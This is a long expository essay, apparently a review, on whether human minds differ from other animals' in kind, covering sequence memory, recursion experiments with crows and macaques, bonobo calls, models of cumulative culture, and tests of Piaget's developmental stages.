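Reindl, Seed and colleagues (2025), in *Humans may not have a uniquely enhanced sequence memory*, think that earlier experiments did not separate remembering an order from realising that the order matters. People meet ordered symbols all the time and are used to guessing what an experimenter wants, whereas an animal has no particular reason to treat two flashes of colour as a sequence.

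They therefore designed a task in which the order had a physical effect. An experimenter dropped two things into an upright, opaque tube on top of a box. If a ball of paper towel went in first, it blocked the tube and kept the reward from falling through. If the reward went in first, it fell into the box and was lost. The participant could point to the tube or choose a smaller reward elsewhere. In the causal version, the experimenter turned the tube over, and any reward in it fell out. In the arbitrary version, the experimenter opened a separate box, which held a reward only if the towel had gone into the tube before the reward.

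Adults averaged 81% correct in the causal version and 69% in the arbitrary one. Children aged 3 to 11 averaged 78% and 52%, so they did little better than chance in the arbitrary version. The 3-year-olds found both versions hard, and among the older children only the 11-year-olds did as well in the arbitrary version as in the causal one. If a good memory for arbitrary sequences is part of human nature, children take many years to use it reliably on a task like this.

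The experiment produced much less evidence about other primates. The monkeys never reached the main test because all but one failed the training. Three chimpanzees completed the planned 300 trials of the causal version and none passed, but the experimenters continued testing and one chimpanzee, Masindi, passed after 324 trials. That is far fewer than the 2,370 trials the bonobos completed without success, although the apparatus, training and species all differed. No chimpanzee completed the arbitrary version, so the experiment cannot show that a causal task helps chimpanzees.

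In a reply, *Results from Reindl et al. (2025) support rather than challenge the sequence hypothesis*, Lind, Wartel and colleagues (2025) point out that most of the animals struggled, as their theory predicts. They add that people reached the passing standard much faster than Masindi. This is true only of the few adults who passed, 8% in the causal version and 3% in the arbitrary one. But people had only 12 test trials, and their average of 81% after so few is still far better than anything the chimpanzees managed.

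The reply also suggests a better experiment, which would compare how hard it is for an animal to tell AB from A alone, from BA and from B alone. In the example above, the distances are about 0.63, 0.53 and 0.13, so an animal that relies on fading traces should find AB much harder to tell from B alone than from A alone or BA. An animal that remembers the order itself should find all three comparisons about equally hard.

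In *Can monkeys and apes use sequence order to resolve perceptual ambiguity?*, Antoun, Murugan and colleagues (2026) trained macaques and bonobos to sort shapes as rounded, squared or pointed, and then to touch one of each in that order. Next they replaced one shape in the sequence with a blend of two. When a blend of rounded and squared replaces the rounded shape, people tend to classify the blend as rounded afterwards. Two macaques and the bonobo Kanzi learned the order but did not show this effect. Kanzi and one macaque had a slight tendency to classify the blend as its other component shape, perhaps because they chose a shape they had just seen.

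Antoun and colleagues urge caution because they had results from only three animals and because people may have silently named the shapes as they touched them. The result also concerns how animals use an order, rather than whether they can remember one.

Cantlon and Piantadosi report that the bonobo Kanzi responded correctly to both "Put some water in the coke" and "Put some coke in the water", which makes it hard to believe that bonobos cannot represent order. There is strong evidence that people learn arbitrary sequences far faster than other animals, but only weak evidence that apes can never learn them, especially since Kanzi was one of the apes that failed with colours.

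### Brackets inside brackets

Some linguists think the distinctively human ability is *recursion*, putting a structure inside another of the same kind. In "The mouse the cat chased ran", a clause about a cat sits inside a clause about a mouse. To understand the sentence, a listener has to pair the last verb with the first noun, much as a closing bracket pairs with an opening one.

In 2020 Stephen Ferrigno, Cantlon, Piantadosi and a colleague tested this with pictures of brackets. They taught people and macaques to touch four brackets in a nested order, { ( ) } on some trials and { [ ] } on others. Then they presented the round and square pairs together for the first time and accepted any order. A participant who had learned to nest would touch ( [ ] ) or [ ( ) ]. One who had learned only to put opening brackets before closing ones would produce crossed orders such as ( [ ) ] about as often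 as nested ones.

American adults and children, and adults from the Tsimane', an indigenous Amazonian people, all learned to produce nested orders. The macaques clearly favoured nested orders over crossed ones only after extra training. Children with better working memory produced nested orders more often.

Liao, Brecht and colleagues (2022), in *Recursive sequence generation in crows*, repeated the experiment with two crows. Four brackets can appear in 24 orders, of which two are nested, so random pecking would produce a nested order about 8% of the time. The crows produced a nested order on 38% of trials, about as often as the children and more often than the macaques before their extra training. The crows produced crossed orders on about 18% of trials.

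The crows could have memorised where each bracket usually comes in the list. To test this, Liao and colleagues trained them on two lists of three nested pairs and then mixed the lists. On some trials each pair kept its old place, so remembering places was enough. On others, two of the pairs had held the same place in training, such as innermost, so the crows could not use remembered places to decide which went inside the other. The crows nested correctly on 65% of the easier trials and 31% of the harder ones. Random pecking would produce a nested order less than 1% of the time.

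Liao and colleagues take the 31% as compelling evidence of recursion. But a bird that knew only the places would have to guess the order of the two opening brackets and of the two closing ones. Half of the combinations are nested, so it should succeed about 32% of the time, half the rate on the easier trials. Liao and colleagues report that a simple model based on places does not fit their data, and the birds almost never produced fully crossed orders. Counting how often the crows crossed only the two competing pairs would settle the matter. If they crossed these pairs as often as they nested them, they were probably guessing.

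Ferrigno, Cheyette and Carey (2025), in *Do Humans Use Push‐Down Stacks When Learning or Producing Center‐Embedded Sequences?*, found that adults learn both nested and crossed patterns and extend them to greater lengths, but find the crossed ones easier. A mind with a ready-made push-down stack, a memory store that keeps the latest open bracket on top, should find the nested ones easier. People's ability to learn nested patterns is therefore weak evidence that evolution gave them a special device for nesting.

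A learner with a small fixed memory can handle four or six brackets, so sequences of that length cannot distinguish fixed from unlimited memory. The experiment can show which pattern an animal has learned, but not whether the animal would extend it to any depth if it had more memory.

### Combined calls in wild bonobos

Recursion is a special case of *compositionality*, in which the meaning of a combination depends on its parts and how they fit together. In 2025 Mélissa Berthet, Martin Surbeck and Simon Townsend reported in *Science* that the calls of wild bonobos are compositional. They recorded about 700 calls and call combinations, and for each one they noted some 300 features of the circumstances. They then applied a method from linguistics to the calls, one that treats words as similar in meaning when people use them in similar contexts.

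They identified four kinds of combination whose apparent meaning came from both calls. In three of them, one call seemed to modify the other instead of just adding to it. In English, "Danish pianist" simply adds two meanings, since the person is both Danish and a pianist, while the "bad" in "bad pianist" modifies "pianist", since the person may be bad only at the piano. Researchers had already found simple additions in other species, but the more complex kind, in which one call modifies another, appeared to be new.

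The main objection is that the method infers meaning from circumstances. A bonobo that is both excited and about to travel might give one call for each reason, and the pair would then occur in mixed circumstances without meaning anything as a pair. Playing recordings to other bonobos would be a better test because it could show whether they respond differently to the combination than to its parts, and whether the order matters. Even if the claim is right, it does not establish recursion, which would require a pair of calls to serve as a single part of a larger combination.

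### One general difference

Cantlon and Piantadosi think it is a mistake to search for a single ability that other animals lack. Researchers have proposed recursion, relational reasoning, reading other minds, imitation and many more, but each proposal leaves most human advantages unexplained. A special device for grammar, for example, would not explain why people are better at remembering pictures. People can memorise more than 2,500 pictures in about five hours, while baboons in a comparable experiment took at least three years to learn 3,500 to 5,000.

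They propose instead that people have greater *information capacity*, so the human mind can store more, and pass more between its parts, in a given time. They attribute this to genetic changes that gave humans more neurons in the cortex, packed more densely. If they are right, animals should partly succeed at every task thought to be uniquely human, people should do better than animals even on simple tests of learning and memory, and a modest increase in capacity should sometimes make a new kind of learning possible.

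One of their main examples is a task in which a learner has to find the odd one out of three objects, with new objects from time to time:

| Learners | Trials to reach 90% correct |
|---|---|
| Monkeys | 3,508 |
| Chimpanzees | 2,208 |
| Children aged 3 to 5 | 203 |
| Children aged 6 | 96 |

Chimpanzees learned about 1.6 times as fast as monkeys, and the younger children learned about 11 times as fast as chimpanzees. Cats and raccoons were still performing at chance after 4,800 trials.

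Kanzi's mistakes with language also fit the theory. He understood sentences in which word order mattered, but had trouble with "Give the peas and the sweet potatoes to Kelly", which adds another thing to remember. His utterances averaged about 1.15 meaningful units throughout nine months of testing, while the average for a young child with similar training rose from 1.91 to 3.19.

### How more capacity could become a difference in kind

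Cantlon and Piantadosi's simplest argument uses the sequence ABAB. The second AB is complete only at the fourth letter, so a learner who can hold just three items never has the whole repetition in mind. They also tested this with a computer model that searches for a rule shorter than the sequence it describes. When the model can hold fewer than four or five items, a rule is generally at least as long as the sequence, so even an ideal learner would just memorise the items.

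This example proves less than it seems to, because a learner who remembers only the last letter can discover that B follows A and A follows B, and so continue ABAB forever without having the idea of repeating a pair. A better example, also theirs, is recognising that ABBA, CDDC and EFFE share a pattern. The letters keep changing, so learning which letter follows which doesn't help, and the learner has to remember the first letter until the fourth arrives.

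Another difficulty is that apes and monkeys can hold four items in memory, at least in some tasks. Cantlon and Piantadosi report that baboons do better than chance at repeating a sequence of four locations. Highly trained chimpanzees that saw six numerals for a fraction of a second touched their locations in the right order 65% of the time, compared with 80% for people. If four or five items were enough for human-like rules, these animals should have such rules. Cantlon and Piantadosi could answer that comparing four items takes more capacity than remembering where they were, and that animals forget faster. That is plausible, but they would need a measure of capacity that does not depend on the tasks it is meant to explain. They acknowledge that measuring capacity directly is a challenge.

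Cantlon and Piantadosi also cite a theorem about computers. If a machine's working memory grows more slowly than log(log n) as the length n of its input increases, it can recognise only the patterns that a machine with a fixed memory can. Slightly faster growth can allow it to recognise others, such as nested brackets. They present this as a case where a small increase in memory brings a new kind of ability.

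The theorem, however, is about how fast memory grows with the length of the input, not how much memory there is. For an input of a million symbols, log₂(log₂ n) is about 4.3 bits, which any animal brain exceeds many times over. No brain adds working memory without limit as its input gets longer, so a person and a monkey are on the same side of the theorem's boundary. A brain with three times the memory can handle longer patterns, but the theorem gives no reason to expect a sudden change between the two brains.

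### What the learning figures leave unexplained

Learning speed in the odd-one-out experiment rises too steeply between chimpanzees and humans to fit a simple version of the capacity theory. A chimpanzee has about four times as many cortical neurons as a rhesus monkey, and a person has about two and a half times as many as a chimpanzee. If the monkeys in the experiment had about as many neurons as rhesus monkeys, and learning speed rose as a fixed power of neuron number, people should need about 1,600 trials, but children aged 3 to 5 needed 203. That prediction is weak because it extrapolates from only two species, but the theory still has to explain why the smaller increase in neurons went with the much larger gain in learning speed.

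Part of the answer may be that the children already had language and years of practice at games set by adults. Cantlon and Piantadosi attribute the children's speed partly to instruction. Chimpanzees that have learned a symbol for "same" also do better at comparing relations. An initial advantage in capacity could therefore grow, because it lets a child learn words that make other things easier to learn.

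The human advantage also varies widely across tasks. Lind and colleagues know of no evidence that animals are worse than people at telling single stimuli apart, yet people can be dozens of times faster at learning short sequences. This looks more like a specific difference than a general one. A defender of the capacity theory can reply that a small disadvantage on each step multiplies over a task with several steps, such as long multiplication. Ghirlanda and colleagues' data count against that reply, because they found no significant difference between animal species in how fast they learned sequences. If capacity varied smoothly across the animal kingdom and determined learning speed, some species should have come closer to the human rate. However, most of the data came from a few species, and the wide variation between tasks could have hidden moderate differences.

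The odd-one-out figures are also consistent with Penn and colleagues' view. An object is odd only in relation to the other two, so people might learn the task quickly because they are better at comparing relations.

### Experiments that could separate the theories

A fair test of the capacity theory would compare learners with similar capacity. Experimenters could give human adults a second task that made their memory for simple items no better than a chimpanzee's, then teach the adults and chimpanzees the same new rule. If the adults still learned it easily and the chimpanzees did not, greater capacity could not fully explain the difference, though experimenters would have to check that the adults were not relying on rules they had learned earlier. If the chimpanzees then learned the rule when all the items stayed in view, limited memory would probably explain their earlier failure.

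Tests of relational matching need displays that are equally varied. After seeing AAB, for instance, an animal could choose between CCD and CDD. Both contain two objects of one kind and one of another, so they have the same entropy, and the animal has to notice which neighbours match. Success with new objects would rule out Penn and colleagues' explanation in terms of variety. To test the idea of mental programs, experimenters could compare sequences of equal length, some with a short rule and some without. People should remember the sequences with a rule better. If an animal had enough memory for either kind but didn't benefit from a rule even after long training, that would be good evidence for Dehaene's hypothesis.

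The fading-trace model offers the clearest way to show a difference in reach, because it specifies why an animal must fail. Suppose A appears briefly and B then stays on for five times as long. With the rates used above, the trace of A falls to about 0.0005, so the remaining traces are practically the same as if B had appeared alone. A person can easily report that A came first. An animal with only traces could not learn to tell this sequence from B alone, however long it trained, although it could tell AB from AA quite well. Lind and colleagues tried to test the model in two bonobos by varying how long each picture stayed on the screen, but the bonobos' choices did not depend reliably on the timing. If apes failed on exactly the sequences that leave matching traces, and learned the others, that would be much stronger evidence of a break than chance performance over thousands of trials.

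## Cumulative culture: whether the jump lies in minds or in what they pass on

Our species is about 300,000 years old, but people began farming only about 12,000 years ago and writing about 5,000 years ago. For most of that time, humans with brains about as large as ours used tools of stone, bone and wood. Their technology was much closer to a chimpanzee's than ours is. Most of the gap opened too recently for a large change in the brain to explain it, so part of the human advantage may lie in what people learn from one another.

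### The ratchet

In the 1990s the psychologist Michael Tomasello and his colleagues compared human culture to a ratchet, a wheel that turns only one way. Someone improves a tool, others copy the improvement accurately enough to keep it, and the next inventor starts from the better tool. Over many generations this produces *cumulative culture*, knowledge beyond what one individual could invent. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* recounts that Tomasello's group thought humans had such a ratchet and other apes did not. If each ape has to work out most of a skill for itself, the skill can never become harder than one ape can manage alone.

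The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that much of what looks like individual intelligence is inherited know-how. *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* describes one of his examples, Robert Burke's 1860 expedition across Australia. Burke and his companion William Wills died the next year beside a creek where Aboriginal people lived well. They had been eating nardoo, a fern that is harmful unless prepared in a way the local people knew. The story shows that clever adults can't quickly replace generations of know-how, although a few hungry men had much less time to experiment than a community does.

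### When knowledge breeds knowledge

A simple model shows how much depends on retention. Suppose each generation keeps a share r of the knowledge it inherits and adds a fixed amount g. If one generation has K, the next has rK + g. Knowledge stops growing when the amount people forget, (1 − r)K, equals the amount they add, which happens at

K = g/(1 − r).

The formula is the same as for Turing's sub-critical mind, so knowledge settles at 10g when r is 0.9 and at 100g when r is 0.99. Slightly better teaching can therefore raise the ceiling a lot, but a ceiling remains as long as people forget anything.

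The ceiling can disappear if knowledge also leads to new knowledge. For example, people who control fire and shape clay can discover pottery. If each generation discovers an extra amount dK in this way, the next generation has (r + d)K + g. Knowledge then settles at g/(1 − r − d) if r + d is below 1, and grows without limit if r + d is 1 or more.

Suppose two populations start with nothing and both keep 95% of what they inherit. In each generation, existing knowledge leads to 4% more in one population and 6% more in the other.

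| Generations | Knowledge when r + d = 0.99 | Knowledge when r + d = 1.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39g | 64g |
| 100 | 63g | 170g |
| 250 | 92g | about 1,100g |
| 500 | 99g | about 14,400g |

After 50 generations, or more than a thousand years, the second population knows less than twice as much as the first. After 500 generations, it knows about 145 times as much, although its members may be only slightly more inventive.

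Published models differ on which quantity matters most. Magnus Enquist and colleagues, in *Why does human culture increase exponentially?* (2008), concluded that transmission alone cannot produce exponential growth and that existing culture must also make people more creative, which is the effect d represents in the simple model. Hannah Lewis and Kevin Laland, in *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture* (2012), found that small improvements in copying could be enough to start accumulation without any major change in the brain. In their model, entirely new inventions mattered little, and combining existing ones mattered more. The two results are compatible because people can combine only the ideas they have kept.

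Neither r nor d has to stay fixed. *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution* points out that learners need more time as knowledge accumulates. At some point they may spend so long learning what is already known that they have little time left to add to it, which brings back a ceiling. Writing and specialisation can raise that ceiling, since no single person has to learn everything.

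### Three million years of stone tools

Stone tools are the best evidence of when accumulation began. Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, compared tools spanning 3.3 million years and dated the start of accumulation to about 600,000 years ago. They measured complexity in *procedural units*, which *Skill and efficiency in Acheulian giant core reduction* describes as separate stages of manufacture, such as getting the raw material or preparing the block of stone. To estimate what toolmakers could do without cumulative culture, they used tools made by other primates and experiments with novice human toolmakers and random flaking.

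According to ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024), toolmaking stayed within this baseline of 1 to 6 units until about 1.8 million years ago. It then took 4 to 7 units until about 600,000 years ago, and 5 to 18 units after that. A cleaver from the middle period is close to the baseline. The last period includes Levallois cores, stones that the maker shaped so that one blow would remove a flake of the intended form. Evidence of hearths, wooden structures, and stone blades fixed to handles also dates from around this time.

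The size of the increase depends on the measure. Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014), in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, count the levels of nested goals involved in striking off a stone flake. They count four for the earliest widespread stone tools and six for tools of the late Acheulean, the last phase of the hand-axe tradition. However, *Complexity and technological evolution* finds no data set good enough to establish that technology in general grows more complex. Most objects of wood, hide and fibre have also rotted away, so early humans may have had complicated skills that left no trace.

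Even if the date is right, we can't tell from it whether the jump came from culture or from minds. In Gingerich's analysis of fossil skulls, brain size began increasing again about 700,000 years ago, shortly before tools became more complex. Larger brains may have made people better at copying, or better tools may have made large brains easier to feed, or both.

An early start also makes the later delay harder to explain. If knowledge had grown by 0.1% in each of the roughly 20,000 generations since 500,000 years ago, it would have multiplied nearly 500 million times. The simple model fits such a long, slow period only if r + d stayed extremely close to 1 or below it, or if populations repeatedly lost what they had gained. Something must then have raised r or d, and many archaeologists have suggested it was growth in the number of people in contact with one another.

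### Population size and Tasmania

The main model of this kind comes from Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*. Every learner in a group of N tries to copy the most skilled person. A typical learner falls short by an amount α, but the results vary, and β measures how widely. A larger group is more likely to include a lucky or gifted pupil who does better than the teacher. In each generation, average skill changes by

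−α + β(0.577 + ln N).

The skill therefore survives only if N is above exp(α/β − 0.577). This is about 620 learners when α is 7 times β, about 1,670 when it is 8 times β, and about 4,550 when it is 9 times β. A population that falls from 4,000 learners to 1,000 can still improve the easiest of these skills but will gradually lose the second, which it could keep before. Henrich assumes that everyone's mental abilities stay the same.

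Henrich used the model to explain the history of Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had only about 24 kinds of tool, while Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more. Bone tools at one site became rarer and then disappeared about 3,500 years ago. Fish bones had vanished from the record across the island by about 3,800 years ago. He estimates that Tasmania had about 800 people who might learn a given skill.

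A cold coast does not by itself lead people to give up such tools. Henrich points out that people in Tierra del Fuego, which has a similar but harsher climate, used nets, barbed spears and sewn canoes, and made bone-tipped arrows in 14 steps. Their population was at least twice that of the Tasmanians, and they were in contact with larger groups to the north.

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject both Henrich's model and his account of the history. They say that bone points are the only artefacts Tasmanians are known to have stopped making. These take only a few simple actions to make, such as breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. Tasmanians went on making baskets, bark canoes and some stone tools that were harder to produce. This is a serious objection, because Henrich's model predicts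 that people lose the hardest skills first. It does not explain why Tasmanians had so many fewer tools than their neighbours, although they may never have had some of the tools they lacked.

The critics also question the model's assumptions about whom people copy. Population size has no effect in simulations where everyone learns only from a parent of the same sex, or where everyone copies the most common behaviour. Henrich had shown that the threshold stays the same if people learn partly from their parents and partly from the best expert, though change is slower. The model therefore requires some learners, but not all, to seek out experts. Studies of small societies find that how people learn varies with the place and the skill being learned.

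Evidence from other societies is mixed. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population size alongside at least one other possible cause of complex technology, and only two supported an effect of population size. One of those colleagues, Collard, had found such an effect in earlier work with Ruttle and others. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (2013) reported that among 40 farming and herding groups, the larger ones had more varied and more complex tools. But larger societies also have more specialists, who can spend longer practising one craft.

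Laboratory experiments on group size conflict too. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, people made paper planes after seeing planes from earlier participants. The planes flew further over successive generations when each person had one earlier maker to learn from, but not when they had two or four, perhaps because they had too much to remember. But *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study of cultural evolution* cites other experiments in which larger or partly connected groups did better. The number of people may matter less than how they are connected. *Insights into drivers of mobility and cultural dynamics of African hunter–gatherers* reports a simulation in which exchange between distant camps could preserve complex culture even where there were few people.

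In Henrich's model each skill has its own threshold, so even if the model were correct, a growing population would pass many small thresholds in turn rather than make a single great jump. The whole culture would have a single threshold only if skills supported one another. *Greater than the sum of its parts?* models this by letting inventions depend on earlier ones and combine with them. Small changes in population size then have disproportionately large effects on how much the population knows.

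### Bees and chimpanzees that learned what they did not invent

Two experiments published on the same day in 2024 tested whether only humans can learn from others what they would not discover alone.

In *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* (2024), Bridges, Royka and colleagues built a small box with sugar solution under a rotating lid. A bee had to push a blue tab out of the way, which earned nothing, and then push a red tab to reach the sugar. Three colonies without a trained bee had access to closed boxes, two for a total of 36 hours each and one for 72, and no bee opened one. Even the bees chosen as demonstrators learned the first step only when the experimenters temporarily put sugar under the blue tab as well.

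Fifteen untrained bees then foraged alongside demonstrators, for at most about 13 hours each. Five learned to open the box, without ever getting a reward for the first step. All five had followed demonstrators that squeezed past both tabs in one continuous movement. Another five bees had demonstrators that pushed the tabs separately, and none of them learned the task. An observer following close behind a squeezing bee made much the same movement, so it may not have needed to understand or imitate a two-step sequence.

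van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, worked with 66 chimpanzees in two groups at a sanctuary in Zambia. To get peanuts from a machine, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer and hold it open, put the ball in, and push the drawer back. None of the 66 did this in three months, although about 75 balls lay nearby and many of the animals tried to get the food. The experimenters then trained one female from each group and held 39 two-hour sessions with each group. Fourteen other chimpanzees learned the skill, all after watching at least nine successes from close by.

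The two phases differed in more than the presence of an expert. In the first, the machine stood in the enclosure and released food automatically. In the second, it was attached to a fence, and an experimenter handed out the food. But chimpanzees that had seen more successes learned faster, which supports social learning. Van Leeuwen and colleagues leave open whether the animals copied the actions or just learned which objects and places mattered.

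Some researchers think that apes never copy know-how, and that each ape instead reinvents skills from the range its species can already discover, called the *zone of latent solutions*. The new result counts against a strict version of this view, but it does not show that chimpanzees can copy every skill. In *Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn how to make and use sharp stone tools*, four chimpanzees failed to learn the skill from any of six kinds of social information.

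Each experiment concerns a single invention, which people supplied. In a ratchet, one learner must also improve the skill and others must keep the improvement, and this must happen many times. Homing pigeons come closer. Bridges and colleagues describe an experiment in which pairs of pigeons found more efficient routes when experimenters repeatedly replaced one bird with a newcomer. But a single pigeon could in principle have found the final route.

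The bees also show why learning from others is different from a change of reach. They never opened the box on their own, but they could learn to with training, so the skill was always within their reach. The demonstrators changed what the other bees had a chance to learn. Human culture may work the same way on a much larger scale. For example, many teenagers can learn calculus, though nobody could invent it from nothing in one lifetime.

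### Whether only human culture is open-ended

If animals can accumulate improvements, human culture must differ from theirs in some other way. In *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, Morgan and Feldman (2024) compare human culture with animal cultures, epigenetic inheritance, and parental effects such as what a mother provides for her offspring. Epigenetic inheritance passes on chemical changes that alter how genes work without altering the genes themselves. They conclude that neither accumulation nor accurate transmission is unique to humans.

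They argue that human culture is unique in being *open-ended*. SciTechDaily quotes Morgan as saying that it "never has to stop". The other systems accumulate changes until constraints stop them. Humpback whale songs, for example, become more complex over time, but whales have not developed anything like written music.

Others dispute how much animal cultures accumulate. *The transition from animal to human culture* says that animal traditions may spread and persist but generally do not improve. Either way, it is hard to establish that human culture has no limit, because we can observe only a finite stretch of it. In the retention model, a population with r + d = 0.999 has a ceiling of 1,000g, but it would be very hard to distinguish from a population with r + d = 1 and no ceiling. After 250 generations, the first would have about 221g and the second 250g.

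Derex (2022), in *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena*, thinks that human culture is open-ended because people keep finding new natural effects to use, rather than only improving tools that rely on familiar ones. A toolmaker can sharpen a stone edge only up to a point, but someone who discovers that heated resin sticks to stone can start fixing blades to handles, which opens up a new range of tools to improve. Winters (2019), in *Escaping optimization traps*, reaches a similar conclusion from a model in which growth becomes open-ended only if people explore new problems quickly enough. Otherwise they keep perfecting solutions to old ones.

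### How much minds had to change

Human history since the start of farming is good evidence that a population's knowledge can grow rapidly while individual minds change little. In a few hundred generations, people went from stone tools to spacecraft, with no comparable change in the brain. Children also grow up speaking the language and using the technology of whichever society raises them. Societies can therefore differ greatly in what they know without large differences in what their members can learn.

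The same argument does not work for apes. The bonobo Kanzi grew up among people and learned things that no wild bonobo is known to have learned, but his utterances stayed much shorter than a child's. Human culture was available to him, but he could take in only part of it.

Both r and d depend partly on individual minds, since a learner with a poor memory for sequences will lose more of a 14-step recipe and have fewer ideas to combine. A modest improvement in memory or attention could therefore have taken human ancestors past a threshold that no other ape population reached. Most of the gap in knowledge between people and chimpanzees would then have built up outside the brain, over many generations. On this account, the size of that gap is a poor guide to how much their minds differ.

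## Children's reasoning: whether development moves in stages

A species changes too slowly for anyone to watch, but a child's reasoning can change within months, and researchers can test the same child before and after. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget thought this development goes through distinct stages. His best-known evidence is the *conservation* task. A child agrees that two identical glasses hold the same amount of water. The experimenter then pours the water from one glass into a taller, narrower one and asks whether the amounts are still the same. Most four- and five-year-olds say the taller glass has more. A few years later, the same children say the amounts are still the same.

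### What Piaget claimed

Piaget described four stages, and the ages are approximate:

- *Sensorimotor* (birth to 2): infants know things by looking at them and handling them, and learn that objects still exist when out of sight.
- *Preoperational* (2 to 7): children use words and mental images, but tend to judge by one striking feature, such as the height of the water.
- *Concrete operational* (7 to 11): they reason logically about real objects and events.
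- *Formal operational* (from 11): they can also reason about possibilities and test them systematically.

Piaget thought children in the third stage gain *operations*, mental actions they can combine and reverse. A child can then imagine pouring the water back, see that the new glass is narrower as well as taller, or reason that nobody added or removed water. He believed these operations form a single structure that a child uses for many different problems. He also held that every child goes through the stages in the same order and that each stage incorporates the one before. So he was claiming a change of mechanism that affects much of a child's thinking.

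Researchers had not agreed on how to identify such a change. The psychologist Kurt Fischer complained in 1983 that, even after hundreds of studies, a team that found a real stage might not recognise it.

### The cusp model

*Stagewise Cognitive Development* (van der Maas and Molenaar, 1992) made the most exact proposal. It used *catastrophe theory*, a branch of mathematics about how gradual causes can have sudden effects. In the model, a child looking at the glasses has two tendencies, to judge by how the water looks and to reason about the pouring. If both are weak, she guesses. If only one is strong, she follows it. If both are strong, they conflict, but she still settles on one kind of answer rather than something halfway.

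Let x be the child's score, measured from the level of guessing. Let a be the balance between the pulls, positive when the pull towards the right answer is stronger, and let b increase with their combined strength. The score settles where

x³ − bx − a = 0.

A magnet near its critical temperature follows an equation of the same form, with an outside magnetic field in the role of a.

The equation is easier to understand as x³ − bx = a. If b is zero or negative, the left side always rises with x, so each value of a gives just one score, and the score changes smoothly as a does. If b is positive, the left side rises to a peak at x = −√(b/3), falls to a trough at x = √(b/3), and then rises again. The peak has a height of (2b/3)√(b/3), and the trough is equally far below zero. When a lies between these two heights, the equation has three solutions. Squaring both sides turns this condition into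 a² < 4b³/27, or

4b³ > 27a².

The middle solution is unstable, so a small disturbance sends the child up or down to one of the two stable solutions.

Suppose b is 3, which puts the peak and the trough at 2 and −2. A child starts with a at −3 and a score of about −2.1. As a rises to 2, her score rises gradually to −1. Past that point the lower solution no longer exists, and her score jumps to 2. If a then falls, her score stays high until a reaches −2, where it drops from 1 to −2.

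The conservation task suits this model because children who go by height choose the wrong glass every time, so they do worse than children who guess. Very young children score at about chance, four- to six-year-olds below it, and older children above it.

### What the model predicts about a child

The model predicts several signs that an experimenter can look for:

- *Bimodality*: on a test with many items, children get nearly all of them right or nearly all of them wrong.
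- *A gap*: a child who is halfway to conservation does not get half of the items right, because the middle state is unstable.
- *A sudden jump*: a child tested every few weeks goes from low scores to high ones between two tests.
- *Hysteresis*: if the experimenter makes the objects look more and more misleading and then reverses the steps, the child changes her answer at one point on the way out and changes it back at another on the return.
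- *Slow recovery*: when the experimenter unsettles a child who is close to changing, she takes longer than other children to return to a steady answer.
- *Greater variability*: a child's answers become less consistent near the change.
- *Divergence*: as both pulls grow stronger, children who began almost alike split into high and low scorers.

Hysteresis is stronger evidence than bimodality or a fast rise, because rapid but continuous improvement could also produce those two. But its absence would not refute the model, because random disturbances can push a child into the other stable state early, which brings the two switching points closer together.

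Piaget's interviews came close to testing for two stable states. After a child answered, the interviewer would argue for the opposite answer. A child with only one stable answer should resist, while a child in transition might switch, and switch back when the interviewer changed sides. But a child may also switch to be polite to the adult.

### Tests on conservation

In 1970 Peter Bentler gave a conservation test to 560 children aged 4 to 8. Their scores fell into two clusters. Bentler had expected a third cluster of children in transition, so he took the result as evidence against stages. Van der Maas and Molenaar drew the opposite conclusion, because their model has no stable state in the middle. They also plotted the scores separately for each half-year of age, which avoids most of the effect of pooling ages, and saw signs of a sudden change there too.

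A better test follows the same children over time. For *Catastrophe analysis of discontinuous development* (1995), van der Maas and Molenaar put a computer in each of four classrooms and tested 101 children, aged 6 to 10, in 11 sessions over seven months. In some items, equal amounts of liquid ended up at different heights, and in others, unequal amounts ended up at the same height, so a child who judged by height would call them equal.

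Seventy of the children showed no significant improvement. The other 31 used both a height rule and full conservation at some point, and 24 of them went from low to high scores between two sessions, within about three weeks. One child changed during a pause of about 30 seconds in the middle of a session.

A step fitted the records of those 24 children better than a very flexible smooth curve did. This is weaker evidence for a sudden change because van der Maas and Molenaar had selected children with a sharp rise and lined up their records at the point of change. They accept that a fast continuous rise could fit in the three weeks between two sessions. Still, three weeks is very short compared with the years over which different children make the change.

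The choice of test probably does not explain the jump. In a separate group of 94 children, the computer test and a traditional interview agreed on whether the child could conserve for 79 of them. Requiring a good explanation in the interview as well made little difference.

As an intermediate step, some children answered "equal" to every item, even when the amounts were different, as if they had discovered that pouring doesn't change the amount and applied the idea too widely. Children in transition accounted for 15 of the 27 cases, and seven of them did it just before they began to conserve. This supports Piaget's view that children construct the new idea rather than just stop being misled by height.

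The search for hysteresis was inconclusive. An experimenter rolled one of two equal balls of clay into a sausage 10, 20, 40 and then 80 cm long, and shortened it again in the same steps, asking each time which piece was heavier. Of 65 children, 43 answered correctly throughout. Only a few of the others changed their answers in the way the model predicts, and one child who took the test twice showed the pattern in reverse the second time. In a computer version with liquid, four of 80 children showed the pattern. Van der Maas and Molenaar did not test for slow recovery.

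### Tests on the balance scale

In another of Piaget's tasks, a child sees a scale with weights on pegs at different distances from the pivot and predicts which side will go down. In 1976 the psychologist Robert Siegler described four rules that children seem to follow:

- Rule I: compare only the number of weights.
- Rule II: compare distance as well, but only when the weights are equal.
- Rule III: always consider both, and guess or muddle through when they conflict.
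- Rule IV: multiply weight by distance on each side, which gives the right answer.

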